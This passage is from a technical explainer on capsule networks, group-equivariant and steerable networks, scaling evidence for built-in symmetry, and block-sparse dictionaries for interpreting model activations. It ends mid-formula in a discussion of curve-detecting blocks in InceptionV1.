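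The capsule network's error on ordinary digits was 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many parameters. On pairs of digits whose bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average, the capsule network's error was 5.2% and a convolutional network's was 8.1%. In a test of affine distortions, both networks were trained on digits that varied mainly in position, then tested on digits with small rotations, shears and changes of size. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%, although they were equally accurate on undistorted digits.

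Capsule networks had an error of 10.6% on small colour photographs, about the same as the first convolutional networks had achieved. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network tends to model the background as well as the object.

### Why capsules did not take over

Both headline comparisons turned out to rely on a weak baseline. The convolutional network in the affine test had no global average pooling, a step that averages each feature over the whole image just before classification. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) reports that a plain network with the capsule network's convolutional layers and this one extra step scored 94.1% on the distorted digits. It beat the capsule network on this test, even though capsules were meant to replace pooling.

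On overlapping digits, however, global average pooling did much worse than capsules because it merges evidence from both digits. But a convolutional network that had larger filters and kept features from every location reached 97.1% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the capsule network. These results support the criticism of pooling, but not capsules as the solution.

Gu and Tresp (2019) had already concluded, in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, that routing improves neither generalization nor robustness to distortion. In the later study, adding routing to a simplified capsule network lowered its accuracy on distorted digits from 93.6% to 90.1%, though it did help with overlapping digits.

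*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) examined 121 capsule architectures and provides the most damaging evidence against the underlying idea. If a capsule's length indicates whether an object is present, it should stay the same when the object is slightly distorted. The length changed in every intermediate layer, and it changed more as the distortion grew. The classification loss constrains only the lengths in the top layer, so it does not force the lower ones to indicate presence.

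Many capsules also became "dead", with lengths near zero for every image. The share was 63% in the fourth layer of a five-layer network and reached 84% in other networks. A capsule's activity and its outgoing weights each receive a training signal proportional to the other, so once both are small, neither recovers. Mitterreiter and colleagues also found that the routing hardly varied from image to image, so it did not indicate which parts belonged to which object. The best capsule network they knew of classified 60.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the best other networks reached about 90%.

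In *Matrix capsules with EM routing*, Hinton and Frosst (2018) later gave presence its own unit again and stored the pose in a 4 by 4 matrix. In *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders*, Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues trained capsules without labels. They reached 98.7% on digits but only 55% on photographs of house numbers, both the best unsupervised results at the time.

### Building equivariance into the weights

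Group-equivariant networks fix how their features change with pose by design rather than through training. The simplest kind applies each filter in several orientations, for example four. Turning the image by 90° then only shifts the order of the four outputs, as with the shifted copies of a template in Anselmi and colleagues' theory. The network keeps that order instead of pooling over it, so it needs one channel for every orientation.

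Steerable networks save channels by storing a short vector at each point of the image and fixing in advance how it turns when the image does. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, describe all such networks for images in one framework, and remark that their features can be seen as fields of capsules. A layer's filter k(x) is now a matrix at every point x, and it has to satisfy

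k(gx) = ρ_out(g) k(x) ρ_in(g)⁻¹.

The filter's value at a rotated point must equal its value at the original point, with the input rotated back and the output rotated forward. This constraint is linear in the filter, so one can solve it once, store a basis of solutions and learn only the weights on that basis. When the input is an ordinary grey-scale image, the solutions are steerable filters.

A network needs nonlinear steps between these linear layers, but the usual one, ReLU, breaks the scheme because it sets negative numbers to zero one coordinate at a time. The table applies ReLU to a vector and to the same vector after a quarter turn, and compares it with two nonlinear steps that change only the vector's length.

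| Nonlinear step | Output for (3, 4) | Output for (−4, 3) | Still a quarter turn apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU on each coordinate | (3, 4) | (0, 3) | No |
| Shorten the vector by 2 | (1.8, 2.4) | (−2.4, 1.8) | Yes |
| Multiply by a gate of 0.5 | (1.5, 2) | (−2, 1.5) | Yes |

The ReLU acts on each of the two coordinates separately, so it does not generally commute with a rotation, which mixes them. (This is not a problem in the network with four orientations, where a turn only reorders the channels.) Any step of the form σ(v) = η(‖v‖) v/‖v‖ satisfies σ(Qv) = Qσ(v) for every rotation Q, because Q preserves the norm. The second row is the "norm-ReLU", which also sets vectors shorter than the threshold to zero. Squashing has the same form. In the third row, a separate invariant feature sets the gate, and *3D Steerable CNNs* (2018) settled on this version after considering norm-based ones.

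Nonlinearities that change only a vector's length have the drawback that they can't turn it. An alternative is to treat the vector as the Fourier coefficients of a function of angle, sample that function at several angles, apply an ordinary nonlinearity to the samples and transform back. According to *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024), this generally performs better. The equivariance is then usually only approximate because of aliasing, but Franzen and Wand (2021), in *Nonlinearities in Steerable SO(2)-Equivariant CNNs*, make it exact for polynomial nonlinearities.

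Too much symmetry can also hurt performance. Edges in photographs occur at every orientation, but whole scenes are usually upright. Weiler and Cesa therefore made the early layers equivariant to all rotations and the later layers equivariant to only some. Using their layers in standard networks improved accuracy on three collections of photographs.

### The case for discarding

A classifier's final output should not depend on a nuisance such as pose, so some step in the network has to remove it. The networks that Weiler and Cesa compared on digits all end with an invariant step. Researchers still disagree about how early that step should come.

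Early pooling makes the readout simpler. Suppose a pattern is present at one of four phases, with projections (5, 0), (0, 5), (−5, 0) and (0, −5), and its absence gives (0, 0). No weighted sum of the two coordinates can separate presence from absence, because the four projections average to (0, 0). A threshold on the norm can separate them, because the norm is 5 at every phase and 0 when the pattern is absent. Pooling also gives the next layer one input instead of several, and the results on distorted digits show that plain averaging can be robust enough when there is a single object and only its identity matters.

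The need for fewer training examples is a weaker argument for discarding pose early. Anselmi and colleagues calculated a hundredfold reduction for a small object in a large image, but this reduction comes from the classifier's invariance to position. A network can have the same invariance if it keeps position until its last step and discards it there.

Some tasks, however, need the pose itself. *Relationships between the degrees of freedom in the affine Gaussian derivative model* (Lindeberg, 2025) cites earlier results in which matching filters to the distortion between two views made estimates of a surface's slant up to ten times as accurate. In Lindeberg's theory, the primary visual cortex keeps equivariant responses so that higher areas can compute invariants from them.

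### Does built-in equivariance still help at scale?

The alternative to building symmetry into a network is data augmentation, or training an ordinary network on rotated or shifted copies of its examples. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, used data augmentation in 2024, whereas its predecessor had used an equivariant architecture.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with an equivariant one at predicting how colliding rigid objects move. With little data, the equivariant model was far more accurate, but augmentation closed the gap if the ordinary model saw each example thousands of times. With unlimited data, the equivariant model had about half the error of the ordinary one for the same number of arithmetic operations, throughout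 the range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹.

According to their fitted curve, the ordinary model would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. But counting operations overstates the equivariant model's efficiency, because its many small steps use the hardware poorly. Training times for the same number of operations differed by up to a factor of ten, which could cancel most of its advantage until someone writes faster code.

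Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariant networks over non-equivariant ones grows with the computation spent on training. The networks learned the energy of a molecule, which is invariant to rotation, and the forces on its atoms, which rotate with it. For both kinds of network, the error fell as a power of the training computation.

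| Network | What its features carry | Exponent | Fall in error with 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No built-in rotation symmetry | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Higher-order directional features | 0.40 | 60% |

The ranking was the same when they measured hours of computer time. Augmentation kept the unconstrained network from overfitting but left its exponent at 0.14. The four networks differ in more than symmetry, so we can't attribute the whole gain in the table to symmetry, though giving eSEN higher-order features also improved its exponent. "At scale" is relative here, since each model had to fit on one graphics processor, and Brehmer and colleagues' largest run used about a millionth of the computation behind the largest language models of its day.

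Classification results from 2026 are also mixed. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a very small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes. It learned to ignore rotation, shifts or changes of size from few transformed copies, and this generalized to larger transformations than it had seen. Combinations of these were harder, and transformations that distort angles were harder still. The transformer can learn to ignore rotation partly because it compares two points x and y through a score xᵀBy. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to their inner product, which stays the same when both points rotate together. After training with 16 rotated copies of each shape, rotating a shape hardly changed the pattern of scores.

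Convolutional networks gain less from augmentation. In *GC-LIF* (2026), ordinary convolutional networks trained on upright images lost between 19 and 59 percentage points of accuracy when the test images were rotated by multiples of 90°. Training with rotated images recovered much of that loss, but equivariant networks trained without them still did clearly better than the augmented networks on three of five datasets. An equivariant version with spiking units did clearly better on all five, by up to 23 points.

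*Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that a network trained with augmentation missed a target accuracy that an equivariant model reached, but matched that model once it also averaged its predictions over all transformed copies of each test input. That equivariant model pools only its final output, so the two procedures amount to the same calculation. Averaging at test time wouldn't reproduce a network that keeps pose in its inner layers. It also did little for molecules, where Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that it lowered the error by a constant factor and soon stopped helping.

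The evidence only partly supports the common belief that built-in symmetry matters most when data are scarce. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) confirms it for turbulence models that use a neighbourhood of each point, but finds no advantage from built-in symmetry in models that use one point at a time. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), an equivariant model for predicting properties of small molecules improved faster as data grew, but a model trained with data augmentation was sometimes more accurate on the smallest training sets.

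GemNet-OC is an exception in the table of exponents. It passes on only distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule rotates, but it scaled better than EGNN, which carries vectors. Some of its angles involve four atoms, so it computes how the atoms are arranged relative to one another before it discards the orientation of the whole molecule.

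## How do subspace dictionaries for neural networks use the norm?

Subspace dictionaries for neural networks mostly use the norm to choose which blocks describe an activation. They then pass every coordinate of the chosen blocks to the decoder, whereas an energy model passes on only the norm. Bilinear autoencoders are closer to energy models because their latents (the numbers in their code) are sums and differences of squared projections.

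### Features that need more than one direction

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so reading along one direction also picks up some of the other features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a nonlinear decoder can suppress this interference if few features are active at once. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on this sparsity, but they give each feature a single direction.

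In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) worked out when a feature needs several directions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude may be independent, and a text that names one breed of dog usually activates only that breed's direction. A circle is irreducible. If all angles are equally common, cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is 1, the other must be 0, and the same is true however the axes are rotated.

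Researchers looked for multi-dimensional features in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE directions that pointed in similar ways and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year lay in order around a circle. Altering these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use them to do arithmetic with days and months.

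Newer evidence suggests that the weekday circle does not represent time continuously, contrary to what Engels and colleagues reported. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at a steady speed. The model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Adding a time of day to the text shifted a weekday's angle by at most 6.3°, though neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. A feature can therefore span two dimensions without encoding a continuous variable.

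### Why single directions fragment a subspace

Two directions can span a plane, but most points in the plane need both. Engels and colleagues argue that an SAE's sparsity penalty discourages using only two directions, because it penalizes every active direction. A dictionary with many directions in the plane can instead represent each point using one direction, with a small error.

With N evenly spaced lines through the origin of a plane, every point is within 90°/N of the nearest line, so approximating a point by its nearest line gives an error of at most sin(90°/N) times the point's length. Keeping the error below 10% of that length takes 16 lines, and keeping it below 1% takes 158. If coefficients cannot be negative, as in many SAEs, the dictionary needs about twice as many directions.

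Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this result. Suppose that a feature spans d dimensions and the dictionary may use at most k directions for it at a time, with k less than d. To reconstruct every instance of length t with an error of at most ε, the dictionary then needs at least

C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. Once k reaches d, a basis of d directions is exact. For a feature with six dimensions, the bound grows as follows.

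| Directions active at once | Exponent | Growth of the bound when the error is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 times |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| 6 | none | none, since six directions are exact |

The theorem assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of directions in its subspace. The days of the week do not meet this assumption because they are seven separate values, and seven directions would represent them exactly. A smooth curve winding through six dimensions does not meet it either, and the number of single directions it needs grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

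In a test on artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi cut the number of directions an SAE could use for each activation from 64 to 32. The number of directions that carried most of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647, while for a four-dimensional feature it stayed near eight. Reconstruction also got worse.

Many SAEs use an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sizes of the coefficients rather than their number. This also favors adding directions to the dictionary. On two perpendicular axes, the coefficients for the point (3, 4) sum to 7. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), a single coefficient of 5 represents the same point. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a feature spread evenly over a sphere and a small enough penalty, adding any direction in the subspace other than the existing axes lowers the average loss of the best code. The proof does not cover SAEs that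 keep only the k largest coefficients.

Allowing more active directions does not reliably stop an SAE from fragmenting a feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes shattering, where separate directions respond to separate parts of a feature, from dilution, where many directions respond at once and no small group accounts for the whole feature. On artificial sums of known shapes, SAEs were best at finding compact groups when about four directions were active, and did worse with fewer or more. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations even if it splits a feature into several latents.

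### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, make the block the basic unit. They model an activation as

x = Σ D_g z_g + noise,

where the sum runs over a few active features. The b columns of D_g are an orthonormal basis for the subspace of feature g, and z_g holds the b coordinates within it. Inside its subspace, a feature may trace a circle, a sphere or another curved shape.

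Suppose that each block is usually off and, when on, is equally likely to be anywhere inside a ball. With Gaussian noise, the most probable code minimizes

½‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

The penalty for an active block is λ wherever its coordinates lie, so splitting a subspace into local pieces does not reduce it. Fel and colleagues also derive a value for λ, but it should not be taken literally, because the derivation compares a probability with a probability density and the result therefore depends on the units of measurement. The form of the penalty does not depend on those units.

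Finding the best set of blocks is computationally hard in general, so Fel and colleagues train three kinds of "block-sparse featurizer" that each compute a code in a single pass.

| Version | How it computes the coordinates | How it selects blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Separate linear encoder plus a constant | Keeps the k blocks with the largest norms |
| Grassmannian | γD_gᵀx, with one learned scale γ for all blocks | Keeps the k blocks with the largest norms |
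| Group lasso | Separate linear encoder plus a constant | Shortens every block and drops those that reach zero |

Suppose three blocks have coordinates (3, 4), (0, 4.5) and (2, 2). Their norms are 5, 4.5 and 2.83, so with k = 1 the first two versions keep (3, 4) unchanged. An SAE that kept the largest single coordinate would instead keep the 4.5 from the second block. The group lasso version shortens each block by a learned threshold, as the norm-ReLU does in a steerable network, and its training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the norms.

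None of the three applies a ReLU to individual coordinates. Doing so would restrict the coordinates to nonnegative values, which cover only a quarter of the plane in a two-dimensional block, or an eighth of the space in a three-dimensional one.

Fel and colleagues tested feature recovery on artificial activations in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of four features drawn from a set of 128. Half were single directions and half were shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed.

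| Method | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true active subspaces | 0.99 |
| The three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE, which also uses multidimensional units | 0.71 |
| SAE | about 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 |

The SAE's score counted as many of its best-fitting directions as each feature required, so having only one direction per latent does not explain its low score. SMixAE's score rose to 0.85 when its coordinates could be negative and its blocks were selected by norm. The mixture of factor analysers assumes that each activation comes from one subspace, so it cannot describe an activation that sums contributions from four. Adding up contributions from several of its subspaces raised its score to 0.88.

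The test shows that block selection works when activations are sparse sums of low-dimensional features. The test data were generated from the same model that motivated the method, so the result is not evidence that activations in real networks have this form.

### How many dimensions does a block use?

Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on real activations from the last layer of DINOv3, an image model. Reconstruction always improved with larger blocks, so they could not use it to choose the right block size. Instead, they estimated how many bits it takes to transmit an activation to a given accuracy, counting the bits for the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

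Grouping directions into blocks shortens the list of which ones are active. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same 48 directions individually out of 12,288 takes about 449 bits. Larger blocks also leave less error, but they have more coordinates to transmit.

At an error of 20%, which barely affected classification and segmentation, the Grassmannian version needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions. The vanilla version needed the fewest with blocks of one to three, so single directions were the best choice in some settings. Fel and colleagues note that the number of bits changes little near these minima, and they trust the general advantage of small blocks more than any exact size.

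They also measured each block's stable rank, which indicates how many of its dimensions the block uses. The stable rank is the block's total variation divided by the variation along its strongest direction, so it is 1 if the block uses a single direction and b if it uses all b dimensions equally. The average stable rank settled between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions.

That result depends on the measure. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions, was about 60% to 66% of the available dimensions for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions at b = 16, or roughly ten dimensions. For the group lasso version, it was about three. A typical block therefore has a few dominant directions, but the others are not necessarily empty. These figures count the dimensions of the subspace, which can exceed those of the shape inside it. A circle, for example, has one degree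 of freedom but spans two dimensions.

### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi designed their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, SASA, for language models. Block k has an encoder E_k and a decoder D_k, and the gate keeps the s blocks with the largest ‖E_kx‖. SASA minimizes the average of

‖x − Σ D_kE_kx‖²

over the activations, where the sum runs over the selected blocks, plus a penalty λ Σ ‖D_kE_k‖_* over all blocks.

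The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. The nuclear norm of D_kE_k is 2 if the matrix projects onto a plane and 4 if it projects onto a four-dimensional subspace. The penalty therefore tends to remove directions that contribute little to a block. On artificial data, it lowered the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still above 1. Blocks matched to eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9.

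The penalty can also favour keeping a feature in one block. If two blocks each handle half of a feature's occurrences, and each half still varies in all the feature's directions, then both blocks must span the whole subspace and the penalty counts the same directions twice. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution almost always uses a single block, provided that one block is active at a time, λ is small enough and the data consist of one noiseless feature spread evenly over a sphere. They have not extended the proof to noisy sums of features, where the encoder must also learn to pick the right blocks.

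The SASA dictionary for GPT-2 has 4,096 blocks of width six, 20 of them active, as in the earlier count of norms. It was compared with SAEs that had the same 24,576 directions and a target of 120 active coordinates. The test replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructed ones and measured how well the model still predicted the next word. A score of 100% means no damage, and 0% means as much damage as setting the activations to zero. SASA scored 98.7% and the SAEs 99.6% to 99.7%, so SASA's shortfall from 100% was about three to four times as large as the SAEs'.

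Some loss is expected because SASA must select coordinates in groups of six, while the SAEs can select any 120. Differences in training may also contribute, because only SASA used normalized inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start.

Fel and colleagues found that larger blocks reconstruct better, but they held the number of active blocks fixed, so larger blocks meant more active coordinates. Dalili and Mahdavi matched the number of active coordinates, which leaves the block dictionary with less freedom. Its loss in their comparison is therefore consistent with Fel and colleagues' finding.

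### Selecting a block and reading it out

In both methods, the norm determines whether a block is active, but the decoder uses the block's coordinates. Suppose a block's coordinates are (3, 4) for one activation and (5, 0) for another. If the other blocks are the same, the gate gives the same result for both, because both norms are 5. The decoder then adds 3d₁ + 4d₂ to the first reconstruction and 5d₁ to the second, where d₁ and d₂ are the block's two directions. An energy unit would output 25 in both cases.

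Rotating the coordinates within a subspace therefore doesn't change whether it is selected (selection is invariant), but it rotates the output correspondingly (the output is equivariant). Fel and colleagues draw the same contrast with the energy model and HMAX.

The gate also makes blocks compete more than energy units do. A block with norm 5 is active only if fewer than k other blocks have larger norms. Otherwise, the decoder receives nothing from it. A tiny change in one block can therefore switch off all the coordinates of another. The group lasso version avoids this jump by shrinking a block smoothly to zero as its norm approaches the threshold.

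### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use energies as the latents themselves. Each latent is a quadratic form,

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx,

and they compare three restrictions on the matrix Wᵢ. In the "atomic" version, the latent is a single squared projection, (wᵀx)². In the "composite" version, it is a weighted sum of a few squares from a shared set. The "quadratic" version lets each latent combine the whole set.

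A composite latent with equal positive weights on perpendicular unit directions is proportional to the squared norm of the activation's projection onto their span. Weights can also be negative, as in (w₁ᵀx)² − (w₂ᵀx)², which is high when the activation x lies along w₁ and not w₂. Adelson and Bergen's difference between rightward and leftward energy has the same form.

In practice, even the atomic version can be a difference of two squares, because the network multiplies two learned projections that need not be equal. Their product can be written as such a difference, as in the Reichardt detector.

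Dooms and Gauderis (2025) note in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* that latents can be negative, although each latent has the same value for x and −x.

These latents could not reconstruct x with a linear decoder, since they do not distinguish it from −x. The decoder instead reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which holds the products of all pairs of coordinates. The products are the same for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), but (3, −4) has −12 in place of 12. The matrix therefore loses only the overall sign and keeps the relative signs. (If all activations share a large common component, even the overall sign can be inferred, because −x would have that component reversed.)

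Phase retrieval also treats products as the unknowns. However, a sum of dictionary matrices usually does not have rank one, so the reconstructed matrix may not correspond exactly to any activation.

The activations of the small Qwen 3.5 model that Dooms and colleagues studied have 1,024 coordinates and thus 524,800 different products. With 8,192 latents, the autoencoder has to discard some of this information even without a sparsity penalty. Training never builds the large matrices. If K holds the inner products between the dictionary matrices, the squared error is

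zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴,

which requires only the latents, their overlaps and the length of x.

In every layer tested, the quadratic version had the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. The bilinear autoencoders also had lower errors than an SAE in most layers. For this comparison, Dooms and colleagues converted the SAE's error to the space of products, where a small squared error in a unit-length activation roughly doubles. But the SAE could use only 32 latents at a time, while bilinear latents have no cutoff, so the result does not show that energies are better at equal sparsity.

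Most composite latents needed no more than about five dimensions, and many were nearly one-dimensional, whereas the quadratic latents usually spread over many dimensions. Low-dimensional energies thus appeared only when the architecture favored them.

### When is the gate a projection norm?

The Grassmannian version's gate is a projection norm, up to scale. Its decoder columns are orthonormal and its encoder is their transpose, so

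‖γD_gᵀx‖ = γ‖P_gx‖,

where P_g projects onto the block's subspace. All blocks share the same γ, so ranking them by the gate is the same as ranking them by projection norm. During training this is slightly inexact, because Fel and colleagues restore the orthonormal columns only every 20 steps.

A projection norm measures everything in the activation that falls in the subspace, including interference from other features. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.8). If only the second is present, with size 5, the activation is (3, 4) and its projection onto the first direction has norm 3. A free encoder can avoid this interference by using a vector that differs from the feature's direction. For example, the encoder vector (1, −0.75) gives 0 for (3, 4) and 1 for (1, 0). Its output estimates the first feature better, but it is not a projection norm.

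For an encoder without an added constant, the gate is proportional to the projection norm exactly when E_kᵀE_k = cP_k for some positive number c. The gates rank blocks by projection norm only if c is the same for every block. Neither the vanilla version nor SASA imposes these conditions.

A free encoder also makes the norm depend on the choice of coordinates within the block. For any invertible matrix A, replacing E_k with AE_k and D_k with D_kA⁻¹ leaves the product D_kE_k unchanged, so the block contributes the same vector when it is active. But its code changes from z to Az, and unless A is a rotation or reflection, some codes change in length.

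Limiting the length of the decoder columns does not prevent this. The table compares two versions of a planar block that make identical contributions. One has decoder columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). All of these columns have length one, but the second pair is only 60° apart.

| Contribution | Its length | Code, columns 90° apart | Gate | Code, columns 60° apart | Gate |
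|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.87) | 1.73 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.73 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| (0.5, −0.87) | 1 | (0.5, −0.87) | 1 | (1, −1) | 1.41 |

If this block and a block of norm 1.2 are candidates for one place, the version with perpendicular columns is selected only in the first row, while the other version is selected in both. The whole dictionary's reconstruction can therefore change even though the block's own map stays the same. SASA's rank penalty is also the same for both versions, because it depends only on D_kE_k. Training may favour one version, since the choice of blocks affects the reconstruction error, but not necessarily the one whose gate is a projection norm.

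The length of the decoded contribution, ‖D_kz_k‖, is the same in both versions. Dalili and Mahdavi use this length in some evaluations, including those that treat a block as a single unit. But SASA's gate ranks blocks by the norm of the code, so the block with the largest gate value may not contribute the most to the reconstruction.

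## What is lost when a gated subspace latent is read only by its norm?

At best, the norm of a gated subspace latent shows that some member of a family is present, but not which one. This requires all members to have about the same norm; otherwise, the norm depends on both how strong the feature is and which version of it is present. If a dictionary splits a feature across blocks, or puts several features into one block, the norm may not measure the presence of any single feature.

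### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a block represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 5 around the origin, and all seven are equally likely. The norm is 5 for every day, so someone who sees only the norm learns that the text mentions a day of the week, but not which one. Identifying the day takes log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of information, all of which are in the angle.

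Real blocks may be less regular. The table gives the norms for this circle, for the same circle with its centre moved to (1, 0), and for an ellipse made by scaling the circle's second coordinate by 0.6.

| Day | Angle on the circle | Centred circle | Off-centre circle | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 5 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 5 | 5.68 | 3.90 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | 5 | 4.88 | 3.13 |
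| Thursday | 154.3° | 5 | 4.12 | 4.69 |
| Friday | 205.7° | 5 | 4.12 | 4.69 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | 5 | 4.88 | 3.13 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 5 | 5.68 | 3.90 |

In the last two columns, the norm depends on the day. If every mention of a day had exactly these values, the norm would identify Monday and narrow each other day down to a pair, giving 1.95 of the 2.81 bits. But a feature's strength usually varies too. On the off-centre circle, a Monday at 81% of its usual strength has a norm of 4.86, almost the same as a Wednesday at full strength.

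Unequal norms also affect detection. If a block needs a norm above 4.5 to be selected over the competing blocks, the gate turns off the off-centre block on Thursdays and Fridays. Subtracting the average contribution would make the norms equal again, but the gate uses the uncorrected norms.

The norm is still constant around an off-centre circle if its centre is displaced from the origin at right angles to the circle's plane. In a three-dimensional block, every point on a horizontal circle of radius 3 centred 4 units above the origin has a norm of 5.

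Reading several energies instead of one, such as the squared projections behind the latents of Dooms and colleagues, recovers part of the coordinate. For a centred circle, squared projections onto three different directions in the plane determine the angle up to half a turn. That is enough to distinguish seven evenly spaced days, because no two are opposite each other. With twelve evenly spaced months, January and July would have the same squared projections.

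### Which member of the family?

Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the units that detect a family of words in GPT-2 also distinguish its members. Their ten families included weekdays, months, colours, countries and animals. For each family, they took either the six-dimensional group that best detected it or up to six latents from an ordinary SAE. They then trained a linear classifier to name the member from those coordinates. On new examples, the classifier was right 86.2% of the time with the group's coordinates, compared with 68.9% with the best single-direction dictionary.

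Accuracy rose to 94.8% with up to four groups and to 86.7% with up to 24 single latents. The SAE had therefore kept much of the missing information in other latents, and part of the group's advantage is that it collects this information in one place. The advantage also depends on the settings. In a dictionary half the size, with 240 active coordinates, the group reached 68.0% and the best SAE 65.8%.

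A separate test did read the groups by their norms. A language model wrote a description of each unit from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate the unit. The predictions were right 83.2% of the time for the groups and 86.3% to 88.4% of the time for the single-direction dictionaries. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not fit a group that combines several related values.

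Neither test compared the norm with the coordinates of the same group. In the member test, the classifier received coordinates from both kinds of dictionary. The description test compared the norms of groups with the values of single latents, on a different task. Both results fit the weekday example, but they don't measure how much information is lost by reading only a given group's norm.

Two groups show how a norm-based description can go wrong. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons, and its coordinates place the four categories in distinct regions. Yet the five passages with the highest norms all contain a weekday, so someone describing the group from them would probably call it a weekday feature. Another group has the automatic label "titles and awards related to sports and competitions", but its coordinates form three clusters, one of which consists of the sports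 themselves, such as football and hockey.

### Removing and adding a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened in Mistral 7B. In one experiment, they moved activations around the circles that days and months form in the model's eighth layer. This changed the probabilities of the day and month names, but they describe the effect only qualitatively. The circles came from principal component analysis, so the experiment did not test the coordinates of a learned group.

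After a prompt such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", the model gave weekday names a total probability of 90.0% on average. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed the part of the activation at the first weekday that lay in the weekday group's subspace, that probability fell to 45.2%. The same experiment with months lowered the probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing other groups' subspaces or random ones lowered these figures by less than two percentage points.

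For the reverse test, they replaced the first weekday with an unrelated noun and added the vector that the group contributes on average at weekday names. Doubling that vector before adding it raised the probability of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. The corresponding vector for months raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%.

These figures combine the probabilities of all the names in a family. They show that the subspace affects whether the model produces a weekday at all, but not that the coordinates determine which one.

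The second experiment shows that the points in this group are not centred on the origin. If they lay on a circle centred there, the seven contributions would cancel to an average of zero. Because the average steers the model strongly, the days must share a component that shifts the points away from the origin. Whether their norms differ from day to day depends on the direction of that shift.

### Curves, lighting and pretzels

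In vision models, Fel and colleagues found blocks whose coordinates vary with a measurable property of the image. Their first example is from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Cammarata and colleagues had described neurons that each respond to curves of certain orientations. A single 16-dimensional block responded to curves at every orientation. Its norm can therefore indicate that a curve is present, but its coordinates encode the orientation. If all orientations are equally likely, specifying the orientation to a ten-degree range takes another log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits.

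Fel and colleagues rotated an artificial curve through 360°, and the block's contribution traced a closed path. They split this path into harmonics. The first harmonic, which goes round once per turn of the curve, accounted for 59% of the variance. The second and third, which go round two and three times, accounted for 18% and 12%.

Any closed path can be described in harmonics, so a control tested whether noise could explain the higher ones. When the trained block received an input containing only the first harmonic and random noise of matching strength, the second and third harmonics carried about 0.04% each. The network's own response had stronger second and third harmonics than the block did, at 25.9% and 16.8%, so the block did not create them.

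The higher harmonics sharpen the code. Apart from the path's average position, the inner product between the contributions of two curves whose orientations differ by Δ is, on average, proportional to

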